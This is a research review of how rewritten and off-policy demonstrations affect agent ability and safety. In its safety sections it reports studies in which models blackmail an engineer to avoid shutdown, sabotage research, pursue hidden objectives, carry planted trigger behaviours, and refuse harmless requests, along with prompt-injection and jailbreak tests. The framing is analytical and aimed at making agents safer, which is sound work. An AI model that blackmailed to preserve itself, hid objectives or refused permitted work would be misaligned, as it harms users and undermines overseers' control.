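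The metric takes one pass of the student, and 200 trajectories per teacher predicted the results as well as 5,000. It also worked for choosing among 33 solutions to each problem. Qwen3-14B averaged 78.6 on four mathematics benchmarks after training on the solutions with the lowest ratio, 73.4 with the lowest surprisal and 70.2 with a random choice. However, each student's correlation rests on only 11 datasets, and lowering the cap on the rank from 100 to 50 cuts the average correlation to 0.70. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring the Curriculum*, also report a strong correlation for a metric that combines data quality, difficulty and the student's ability. They found that a dataset's suitability changes as the student trains, so a score computed before training can go out of date.

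For agents, the most relevant metric doesn't involve the student at all. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, define the targeted observation ratio:

TOR = (actions that follow a check of the same or a related path) / (all actions)

Listing "old-runs" before deleting it would count. Each of four teachers supplied 8,100 successful runs on the same command-line tasks, and two Qwen3 students were trained on each set. All scores below are from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

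| Teacher | Teacher's score | TOR of its runs | 8B student's score | 32B student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The four teachers differ in many ways besides how often they check. But the pattern also held within DeepSeek's runs on a fixed set of tasks, where the 32B student scored 14.6% after training on runs with a high TOR and 11.8% after training on runs with a low one. When the researchers left the relevant checks out of the training loss, the student's score on the full data fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. When they left out as many turns at random, it fell to 19.1%. So the checks themselves seem to teach something useful, but it is less clear whether they teach caution, because an agent that lists a folder,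 ignores the listing and deletes everything has the same TOR as a careful one.

### Distance as a predictor of safety

No published study seems to have shown that any of these measures predicts how safely an agent behaves in its own rollouts. The unchecked deletion is the agent's most natural step, so distance could at best help a developer choose between edits that make the same correction.

The nearest evidence comes from chat models. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine kinds of safe answer in each of three experiments, then trained them further on other data. They propose using the original model's perplexity on the safety-trained model's answers as a guide to how much safety survives. The rank correlations between this perplexity and the final rate of harmful answers work out at 0.47, 0.53 and 0.30. With nine points each, none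 is statistically distinguishable from zero. In one experiment, a kind of answer with a perplexity of 4.3 led to 87% harmful responses, while another with a perplexity of 6.5 led to 69%. Natural answers that addressed the specific request did best in all three experiments, but their content could explain this as much as their likelihood.

Any such correlation may also come partly from faulty scoring. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that perplexity and judged harmfulness rose together in fine-tuned models, but the automatic judge had marked many incoherent one-character answers as unsafe. Closeness to the model's own text may matter more for ability than for safety. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), removing self-generated text from the teacher's training data left safety scores about level but reduced general ability.

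Other predictors of safety are based on the content of the training data or its effect on the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with the directions in the model's weights that matter most for alignment. This overlap separated dangerous from safe tasks among seven datasets. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's internal representations during training. Its signal explained 83% of the variation in how far a separate safety score fell, but only after training had begun to change the model.

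Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI auditor read each dataset before training and rate how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehavior. Combined with base rates and the model's earlier tendencies, these ratings ranked a case where misalignment emerged above one where it didn't about 80% of the time. They measured misalignment by changes in the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. When they removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real training dataset, those answers usually improved, but an audit of the models' behavior in open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

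## When a weaker agent cannot learn a stronger model's corrections

A correction that helps one student may be too hard for another. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the student can learn to act as its expert does, but a small agent may be unable to do what a much stronger model does after the same history. Even a student that can follow a correction may lose ability by imitating the style of the model that wrote it. Both problems matter for rewritten demonstrations because the strongest available model is the obvious choice of editor.

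### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, use the term "learnability gap" for their finding that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. They measure it by training two copies of a student and comparing average test scores:

Δ = P(harder data) − P(easier data)

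A negative Δ means the student learned more from the easier data. The students were ten Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and the data were solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. In one comparison, the teachers were QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote long solutions with second thoughts and backtracking, and Qwen2.5-32B, which wrote short ones. In the other, they were the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved, so wrong answers can't explain the differences.

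| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Solution length had a fairly consistent effect. Long solutions were worse for every student up to 3B and better for every larger one. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. The larger teacher was clearly worse only for the two smallest students, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

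Li and colleagues propose mixing one hard solution with every four easy ones. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score across five tests to 45.9 when the mixture combined long and short solutions, and to 45.8 when it combined solutions from large and small teachers. The model's answers also shortened to about 1,250 tokens on average, from 3,400 after training on long solutions alone, when it sometimes repeated itself and failed to stop. But two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and six more correct answers on them account for 3.5 of the 6.1 points that mixing teachers gained over using the large teacher alone. The one-to-four ratio was also the best of several that Li and colleagues tried on the same five tests.

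They trained most students for only two passes over the data, which may have been too few. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models for eight passes on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions. On many tests, scores first fell while answers grew longer, then recovered and passed the starting level. A short run can therefore make a learnable dataset look harmful. Even with longer training, though, the weakest student, a 1.7B model, gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing long answers, while the 14B model improved broadly.

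A student model's size is only a rough guide to what it can learn. Ren and colleagues also trained models on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game, which teach trial and error but little mathematics. Qwen3-14B's score on the AIME24 competition rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, went from 1.7% to 2.3%.

### Strong and weak teachers for agents

Shorter demonstrations can be harder for agents to learn from. In the command-line experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent but the worst teacher. Its successful runs averaged 3.8 turns, compared with 7.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best teacher. Claude skipped many of the checks that a weaker agent needs to see. The best and worst teachers were the same for the 8B and 32B students, so the gap doesn't close at 32 billion parameters.

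DeepSeek's longer runs might have helped because they showed the student how to recover from errors. To test this, Yang and colleagues took tasks that DeepSeek had solved several times and compared its longest successful runs with its shortest. The longest had more turns with errors (3.8 against 2.7), but the 32B student scored 12.7% after training on them and 13.9% after training on the shortest. When they removed every run with an error message, DeepSeek was still the best teacher, at 19.1% against 10.5% for Claude. These results suggest that demonstrating recovery does not always teach it, although the longest runs also contained slightly fewer relevant checks.

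Training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek gave clearer evidence of a learnability gap. The 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude. The 8B student scored only 3.5%, compared with 5.6% after training on Claude's runs. The larger student seems to have learned something from the failed runs that the smaller one couldn't.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, recommends choosing a teacher that suits the student's current ability, but that teacher is hard to identify in advance. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teachers wrote safer training answers, but neither a teacher's size nor its ability predicted how well it aligned the student. The differences between students persisted after reinforcement learning.

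### What another model's style does to a student

The experiment with pirate-style answers, in which models trained on their own off-policy text with little harm, was part of a larger study of off-model data. The study trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on different teachers' answers to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs only one output token. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which require long reasoning. The losses were larger on harder problems and varied greatly between student-teacher pairs.

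Qwen students lost ability even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so imitation of less capable teachers probably does not fully explain the loss. A regression across the student-teacher pairs also predicted a substantial loss when student and teacher were equally good.

How improbable the text was also seemed to matter little. The perplexity of the teacher's text under the student correlated only weakly with the student's loss of ability, and lists of random-looking numbers did less harm than chat answers despite their higher perplexity. General damage to the weights is also an unlikely cause, because when the researchers labeled the student's own answers "mode A" and the teacher's "mode B" and trained on both, the student lost ability only in mode B.

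The researchers' preferred explanation is that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but stopped doing so after training on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Several results support this explanation:

- A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost ability, although those answers had nothing to do with the tests.
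- Starting the student's solution with text that it had written before the training also helped.
- Qwen3 reasoning models kept their ability when they trained on answers without reasoning and then reasoned as usual in the test.
- Showing the student examples of the teacher's answers during training, and removing them for the test, prevented some of the damage in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. It worked less well for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B.

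The researchers say each piece of evidence is weak on its own, though the first is the strongest. But the recovery experiments all used Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, so they don't show that a student recovers as easily from a strong teacher's style. Some of the damage may also go deeper than style. Giving the trained student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and reinforcement learning did not reliably restore performance. Llama-3.3-70B recovered only partly after training that changed all its weights. None of these tests involved tools.

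### The same content from different writers

To separate style from content, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, had different models rewrite the same answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the originals, which expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid shutdown, traits that stand in for any behavior a developer might want to teach. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit.

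The untrained student scored about 73–74% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% with the animal-welfare data and 69% with the self-preservation data. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score to 57–60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, lowered the score no more than the student's own did, so a strong editor can avoid doing extra harm if it writes enough like the student.

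The student learned both traits more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewrites than from its own, so the student's own rewrites preserved ability but taught less of the intended behavior. If the same is true of safety edits, an agent could learn less from corrections that are all rewritten in its own voice.

In this experiment, the higher the student's perplexity on the text, the more ability it lost. The earlier study may have found only a weak correlation because it compared texts as different as chat answers and number lists, where perplexity reflects many things besides style. When the content stays the same, perplexity mostly reflects style. However, the comparison has only four writers, and the extra damage from off-model text appeared only on GPQA. MMLU showed no clear difference, and on MATH the students lost about as much with either kind of rewrite, which fits poorly with the earlier study's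 losses in mathematics.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSY, a method meant to combine a teacher's content with a student's style. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem. Each writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where the other model should take over. The student then writes the final answer. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, the student was Qwen3-8B, and the training problems came from programming contests.

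| Training data | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher's text | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Student's text, written with the teacher's answer in view | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
| TESSY | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

TESSY was the only method that improved the student on both programming tests, which suggests that Qwen3-8B could learn from the teacher once the style was familiar. The third row shows that it isn't enough for the student to write the text itself. The student knew the answer while it reasoned, so this text has the defect of hindsight.

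Reasoning style does not fully explain the failure, either. When the student wrote the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer, the score on another programming test, LiveCodeBench-V5, fell from 55.1 to 35.3, below the 41.3 that resulted when the teacher wrote both.

Similar rewriting can work for safety data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites other models' safety examples in the student's own style. Compared with SFT on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another while maintaining safety. The student lost more reasoning ability when the training data was further from its own text.

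### Training on some of the student's own text

Developers may not need to rewrite the corrections if they also train the student on ordinary text it wrote. Some of the researchers from the chat-answer study tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with 15 bad behaviors. They trained the model to show each behavior only after a trigger, then tried to remove it by training on pirate-style answers from Llama-3.1-8B, without using the trigger. The best method was to then train briefly on the original model's own chat answers. This often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior, and about 320 examples worked best. Developers may not be able to match these results in practice, because the researchers selected checkpoints using the rate of bad behavior, which a developer can't measure without knowing the trigger.

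De la Fuente and Conmy found that the order of training mattered much more. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 Claude Opus answers that reflected a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less self-interested. The student's own text was about 3,000 answers to unrelated requests. The last column averages the rates at which the model chose murder and exfiltration in test scenarios.

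| Training data | GPQA | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| The student's own answers on the same philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers mixed with the student's unrelated ones | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, the student's unrelated ones afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing preserved ability and the trained behavior, whereas training on the student's own answers afterwards erased the behavior. The last row comes from a separate run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. The source of the added text also mattered, as the student scored only 39% on GPQA when Claude Sonnet answered the same 3,000 requests.

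The two studies may disagree about order because they used different amounts of training. Perhaps 320 examples are enough to restore a style but too few to erase a behavior. The studies also had different goals, since one tried to remove a planted behavior and the other tried to instill a new one. Mixing did badly in the first study, but the researchers had tagged the student's own answers, which could have taught the model to keep its old habits for tagged requests.

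A developer who trains an agent on edited disk records could mix in the agent's own runs on unrelated tasks. The developer would need to screen those runs, because they may contain the same carelessness that the edits are meant to remove.

### Copied caution and lost ability

The learnability gap could make an agent less safe in two ways. The agent might copy the form of a careful check without the judgment behind it. For example, it might list the contents of "old-runs", see the only copy of a year of experiments, and delete the folder anyway. Or the training might make the agent worse at its work, so it makes more mistakes and has more to recover from. There is better evidence that off-model training reduces ability than that it teaches caution without judgment, but most of the evidence linking training to poor safety judgments concerns copied caution.

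Students can copy the surface of good reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the strongest teacher, Kimi K3, reasoned at about the same length as their teacher but scored lower than students of any other teacher. Chat models can copy caution in a similar way. In *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-1.7B learned to refuse without learning when to do so after it was trained on short refusals without reasoning. It refused 61.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.2%, but still gave harmful answers to 38.5% of the dangerous requests in HarmBench. When trained on a larger teacher's safety reasoning, it refused only 10.8% of harmless requests, so the lack of reasoning in the training data may matter more than the student's weakness. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) also reports that models that reason about images refused more harmless requests after training on an external teacher's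 safety data.

Ren and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in models trained on long mathematical solutions. Responses to harmful requests often began with a warning, then justified answering "for educational purposes" and gave the harmful details with caveats. This rationalization appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. The study shows that a trained model can express caution without acting on it. It doesn't show that edited records cause this, because the training data contained no safety corrections.

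To test directly whether an agent uses what its checks reveal, researchers could put replaceable files in half of the folders and irreplaceable ones in the other half, then see whether the agent's decision to delete depends on the folder listing. An agent that always looks first but deletes both kinds equally often has learned to check without learning to use the result.

Some of the evidence for lost ability is that models fail to finish tasks. After one version of the training on Claude's answers, Qwen3-32B gave a final answer to only about 71% of GPQA questions, down from 98%. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a case study of a similar failure, in which a small search agent trained by SFT recognized that its first search had failed, then kept repeating almost the same search.

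It is less clear that such an agent does more harm. The Qwen3-32B model trained only on Claude's answers had lost much of its ability but showed the least misaligned behavior in de la Fuente and Conmy's table. But their scenarios test whether a model chooses to do harm, not whether it avoids accidents over a long task. An agent that is just as careful with each decision can still have more accidents if it has to make more decisions. If a disk agent that checks folders 99% of the time wastes its early turns and has to make 15 deletion decisions instead of ten, the share of runs with an unchecked deletion rises from about 10% to 14%.

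## Experiments in which rewritten demonstrations made models safer

Despite these problems, developers have made models much safer by training them on text that the models wouldn't have produced in use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case. A year earlier, Anthropic had found that in fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

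### Good reasons worked better than good behavior alone

The researchers measured progress with honeypots, scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the three test honeypots, the model could resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and an AI judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not misbehaved. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these transcripts lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%.

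The researchers then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. After training on the responses to this prompt, again filtered for good behavior, the model misbehaved only about 3% of the time.

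The model resisted the temptation in every transcript of both datasets, but its reasoning differed between them. In one transcript without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system after weighing mainly how its choice would affect its assigned goals. In one with the instructions, an AI under similar pressure lists its ethical obligations, says that the metric used to evaluate it is inadequate, and decides to challenge the metric through proper channels.

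The most efficient dataset consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faces a dilemma, and contained no honeypots. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Claude wrote the conversations from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It drafted and improved the user's question, then answered it with the relevant section in its system prompt. A fresh instance of Claude then read the whole conversation and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better.

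| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Responses to honeypots, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of data, written with extra instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| More data written with extra instructions | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, user's questions not improved | – | 2% |
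| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

The advice was almost useless without the final rewrite, even though Claude had seen the relevant part of the constitution when it wrote the first answer. Talking about ethical dilemmas therefore doesn't help much by itself, and the quality of the answer seems to matter most.

### Why on-policy origin is not enough

Kutasov and colleagues describe the first set of responses as on-policy, which is accurate apart from the filter. This set did much worse than responses written under a prompt that the model would not be given in use, and much worse than a far smaller set of conversations about other people's problems. This suggests that on-policy origin was not what mattered most.

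One likely reason is that a filter adds little information. If the model already resists 78% of the training honeypots, the KL divergence between its filtered and normal responses is −log 0.78, or about 0.25 nats per transcript. That is a very weak signal for transcripts that average about 3,000 tokens. Extra instructions, by contrast, can change the reasoning throughout a transcript.

The extra instructions were also general principles, the kind of privileged information that did little harm in the research on hindsight.

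However, the experiment tests only one kind of off-policy data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and then trained on it, so it did not have to imitate another model's style. The rewritten advice also isn't part of a longer agent run, so no later tool output has to agree with it and no later action depends on it. The mismatch that begins at turn 7 of the edited disk record therefore doesn't arise here.

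The honeypots are also a limited test of long tasks because, although the model chooses its own actions, the scenario creates the temptation. In the blackmail test, for example, the model reads emails revealing that it is due to be replaced and that the engineer is having an affair. The honeypots don't test how a model handles trouble it caused earlier in a task, such as when it deletes a folder by mistake and has to decide what to tell the user.

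Training on honeypots also failed to reduce misbehavior in held-out automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on difficult advice did best on these audits. Anthropic had used synthetic honeypots to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios so close to a test can hide a problem without solving it. In a follow-up, Anthropic found concerning behavior in a broader set of simulated deployments, despite the progress on blackmail.

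Training on material other than demonstrations also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned AI made no detectable difference in agentic tests.

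### The same recipe with another model's text

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested whether a similar method works with text written by a different model. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution. The students were four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja froze the students' weights and trained small add-ons, such as low-rank adapters, which add a compact correction to those weights.

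Claude Opus 5 also wrote a control dataset using almost the same procedure, but the reference document was a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. If Claude's style or general carefulness made the students safer, the control data should have helped too. Instead, students trained on it became easier to jailbreak.

The constitution data made the models safer. In one test, an agent with simulated access to email could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. The add-ons almost eliminated leaking by Qwen3.5-4B. They also helped against jailbreaks spread over several turns, though the training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Effects on the other three models were somewhat smaller and more variable.

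The best results against these multi-turn attacks came from subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter:

W′ = W + α · (Δ_constitution − Δ_control)

W stands for the original weights, each Δ is the correction learned from one dataset, and α sets the strength. The subtraction removes much of what the two datasets share, such as their tone and format. At α = 1, it raised the rate of successful defense by about 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for the constitution data alone.

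A developer could try the same thing with edited agent records by training one adapter on the safety edits and another on records in which the same editor had only reworded harmless steps. Subtracting the second adapter from the first might remove some of the editor's style while keeping the caution. This is only a suggestion, since Lowet and Kurzeja did not train on agent runs.

The combined add-ons also made Qwen3.5-4B refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and lowered its scores on coding and tool calling. The experiment shows that off-model text can make a small model safer, but the concern about lost ability remains.

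### Learning to confess somebody else's mistakes

An agent that deletes the wrong folder should admit it. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied how the source of a mistake affects training a model to admit it. They used self-report fine-tuning, in which a model answers a factual question and is then asked whether it lied. The answer is wrong in half the examples, and in those the target response admits the error. The loss also covers the wrong answers, because the method is ineffective otherwise.

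The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of this data, which had the same questions and wording but different wrong answers. The on-policy version used mistakes GPT-4.1 had made when it answered each question ten times, while the off-policy version used wrong answers it had never given.

The off-policy version produced more general honesty. In one test, a system prompt told the model to argue for a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. The score was the model's rate of confession after wrong answers minus its rate after correct ones. The model trained on errors it had not made itself scored 48 points, while the model trained on its own errors scored 5, no better than before training.

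The gap was also large in a test that resembled agent work, in which the model tutored a user over several turns while secretly trying to get the user's email address or steer the user to a link. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model trained on foreign errors almost always answered correctly. It was also the only version that reliably revealed the objective when the questions were more open-ended.

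But off-policy training, which used errors the model had not made itself, also taught GPT-4.1 to make errors. On factual questions it had previously answered correctly, it now gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 11% after training on its own errors and 9% before either training. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that off-policy training is useful for auditing a model but unsuitable for a model that people will use.

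They could not explain why foreign errors worked better. The model's frequent and rare mistakes gave almost the same results, which counts against the idea that it treated its own mistakes as correct and so learned little from admitting them. Both trained models also rejected foreign wrong answers 89% of the time, so the model does not seem to have learned to reject only its own answers.

All of these results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, so they need replication. They still count against the assumption that a model's own mistakes always make better training material. For agents, they suggest a risk in training on complete records of accidents. If the loss covers both an agent's deletion of a folder and its later confession, the agent may become more honest about deletions while deleting more folders. Masking the deletion from the loss would avoid this, but it might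 also make the training less effective, because in the factual experiments the method depended on including the wrong answers in the loss.

### Training agents on synthetic safe runs

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested SFT directly on agents, using a new dataset of 18,749 examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals of harmful requests, and Mistral Large completed harmless ones in a simulated environment. The trained agents were then tested on AgentHarm, a free-running test with 176 harmful tasks and 176 matching harmless ones. AgentHarm scores agents mainly on their tool calls.

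| Student | Refused harmful tasks | Progress on harmful tasks | Progress on harmful tasks it did not refuse | Progress on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 67.4% → 50.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 52.4% → 47.3% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 45.8% → 48.1% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

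The agents became much safer, and two of them also became better at harmless tasks. Almost all the safety improvement came from refusals. When an agent did not refuse, it still got about halfway through the harmful task on average. The tasks the agents accepted may have been easier, so this comparison isn't exact.

An agent can refuse an openly harmful request on its first turn. At that point its history contains only the instructions and the request, neither of which depends on the agent, so covariate shift can't affect the decision. This makes AgentHarm a favorable test for off-policy data, even though it is free-running. The disk agent has a harder problem because the request it receives is harmless and the danger appears only later.

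*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes dangers of this kind. Its data generator starts with a harmless tool-use run and inserts a risk into the user's request, a tool description, a tool call or a tool's output. A language model then writes a safe continuation, which should refuse the harmful part but complete the rest of the task where possible. A separate guard model checks the results. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 28,705 of these runs plus 50,000 harmless ones from public datasets.

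The table shows the results on several interactive tests. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the agent performs ordinary tasks while an attacker plants instructions in its tools' outputs.

| Training data | AgentHarm: harm score | Agent-SafetyBench: safe runs | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed / attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed / attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
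| None | 57.5% | 34.4% | 77.2% / 10.5% | 49.4% / 12.1% |
| Harmless runs only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 36.1% / 4.8% | 25.0% / 9.8% |
| Harmless and unfiltered safe runs | 31.9% | 49.3% | 38.5% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 2.5% |
| Harmless and filtered safe runs | 20.3% | 53.2% | 42.5% / 0.7% | 6.1% / 1.0% |

The safety data clearly helped on AgentHarm. On Agent-SafetyBench, most of the improvement came from the harmless runs, which suggests that an agent can look safer just because it uses tools differently.

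An agent that can't complete its own tasks may also fail to complete an attacker's. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop in successful attacks on AgentDojo, where they became about 16 times rarer while completed tasks fell by less than half. The result on AgentDyn is much less impressive, because successful attacks became about 12 times rarer but the agent also completed only an eighth as many ordinary tasks. Training on harmless runs alone had already halved its performance on AgentDyn, and adding the safety data lowered it much further.

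### Rewriting the next step

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the edit at turn 6. They let an agent work in a simulated environment until an evaluator judged its next action unsafe. A language model then explained the danger, and the agent revised the action until the evaluator approved it or the agent had made ten attempts. Each training example paired the history before the unsafe action with the approved replacement.

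One of their cases closely resembles the disk example. A user asks the agent to delete three notes called "financialReport", but a search finds four notes with exactly that title. GPT-4 picks the first three and starts deleting them. After training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recognizes the problem and plans to ask the user.

Zhou and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on two sets of 50 risky situations. The models chose a safe next action in 12–36% of cases before training and in 58–78% afterwards. In 32 cases based on real terminal commands, the share of safe actions rose from 28–47% to 59–72%. When the researchers left two kinds of risk out of the training data, the models still improved by 28% on those risks.

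These fixed-prefix tests started from prepared histories that averaged 2.63 steps. The judge was GPT-4o, which had also approved the training targets, and its judgments matched human ratings only moderately.

The researchers also let the trained agents complete whole tasks, but human raters judged only whether those runs satisfied the user's request. The success rate rose for all four models. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the same runs were unsafe, so these runs do not show whether the safety improvement held outside the prepared histories.

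In the example with the notes, the trained model writes that it will confirm with the user, but its action is an empty final answer, which ends the run. This counts as safe under the next-step score because it deletes nothing. A test of the whole task could also check whether the user received the question.

### When removing the harmful steps did not help

An edited record with no visible harm can still be bad training data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 tool-use runs, some with harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to create a second dataset. In one example, an agent analyzing student submissions lowers the priority of an unrelated process. The edited version keeps only the analysis steps.

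Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and measured how often it leaked confidential information in one of Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Gemini's harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
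| Gemini's harmful runs, unedited | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Training on runs that were harmless from the start did less damage, so the edited runs must have retained something from the original runs. Dixit suggests that the intent behind the original runs affected the choice and order of the remaining steps. The study doesn't identify what the student learned from the edited runs.

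This is different from replacing a harmful step with a careful one, because the student's training data contains no good responses to temptation. The runs also lacked written reasoning, the part of the transcripts that helped Claude most. Dixit sampled the leaking test 1,000 times but used a single prompt, so the results might differ in other scenarios. Still, the results are a reason to check what a model learns from the remaining steps when only the worst steps of a careless agent's run are edited.

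Safety data can also fail to make models safer even without any harmful history. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that the STAR-1 dataset made reasoning models safer, while two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, had limited or negative effects.

### Short runs and ready-made dangers

The most successful rewrites covered many different situations and gave the model better reasons for its choices, drawn from principles it could apply without the editor's help. Replacing an unsafe next step also helped, at least when the agent started from a prepared history. There is much less evidence that repairing one step in a long run and training on everything that follows helps.

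The tasks were also short, at least in the experiments for which researchers report their length. The action sequences behind AgentAlign's data have one to five steps, and Zhou and colleagues' histories have at most nine. *AgentDoG 1.5* doesn't give the length of its training runs, but a benchmark built with the same data generator averages about nine turns. None of these experiments shows how safety changes as a run grows from ten turns to fifty.

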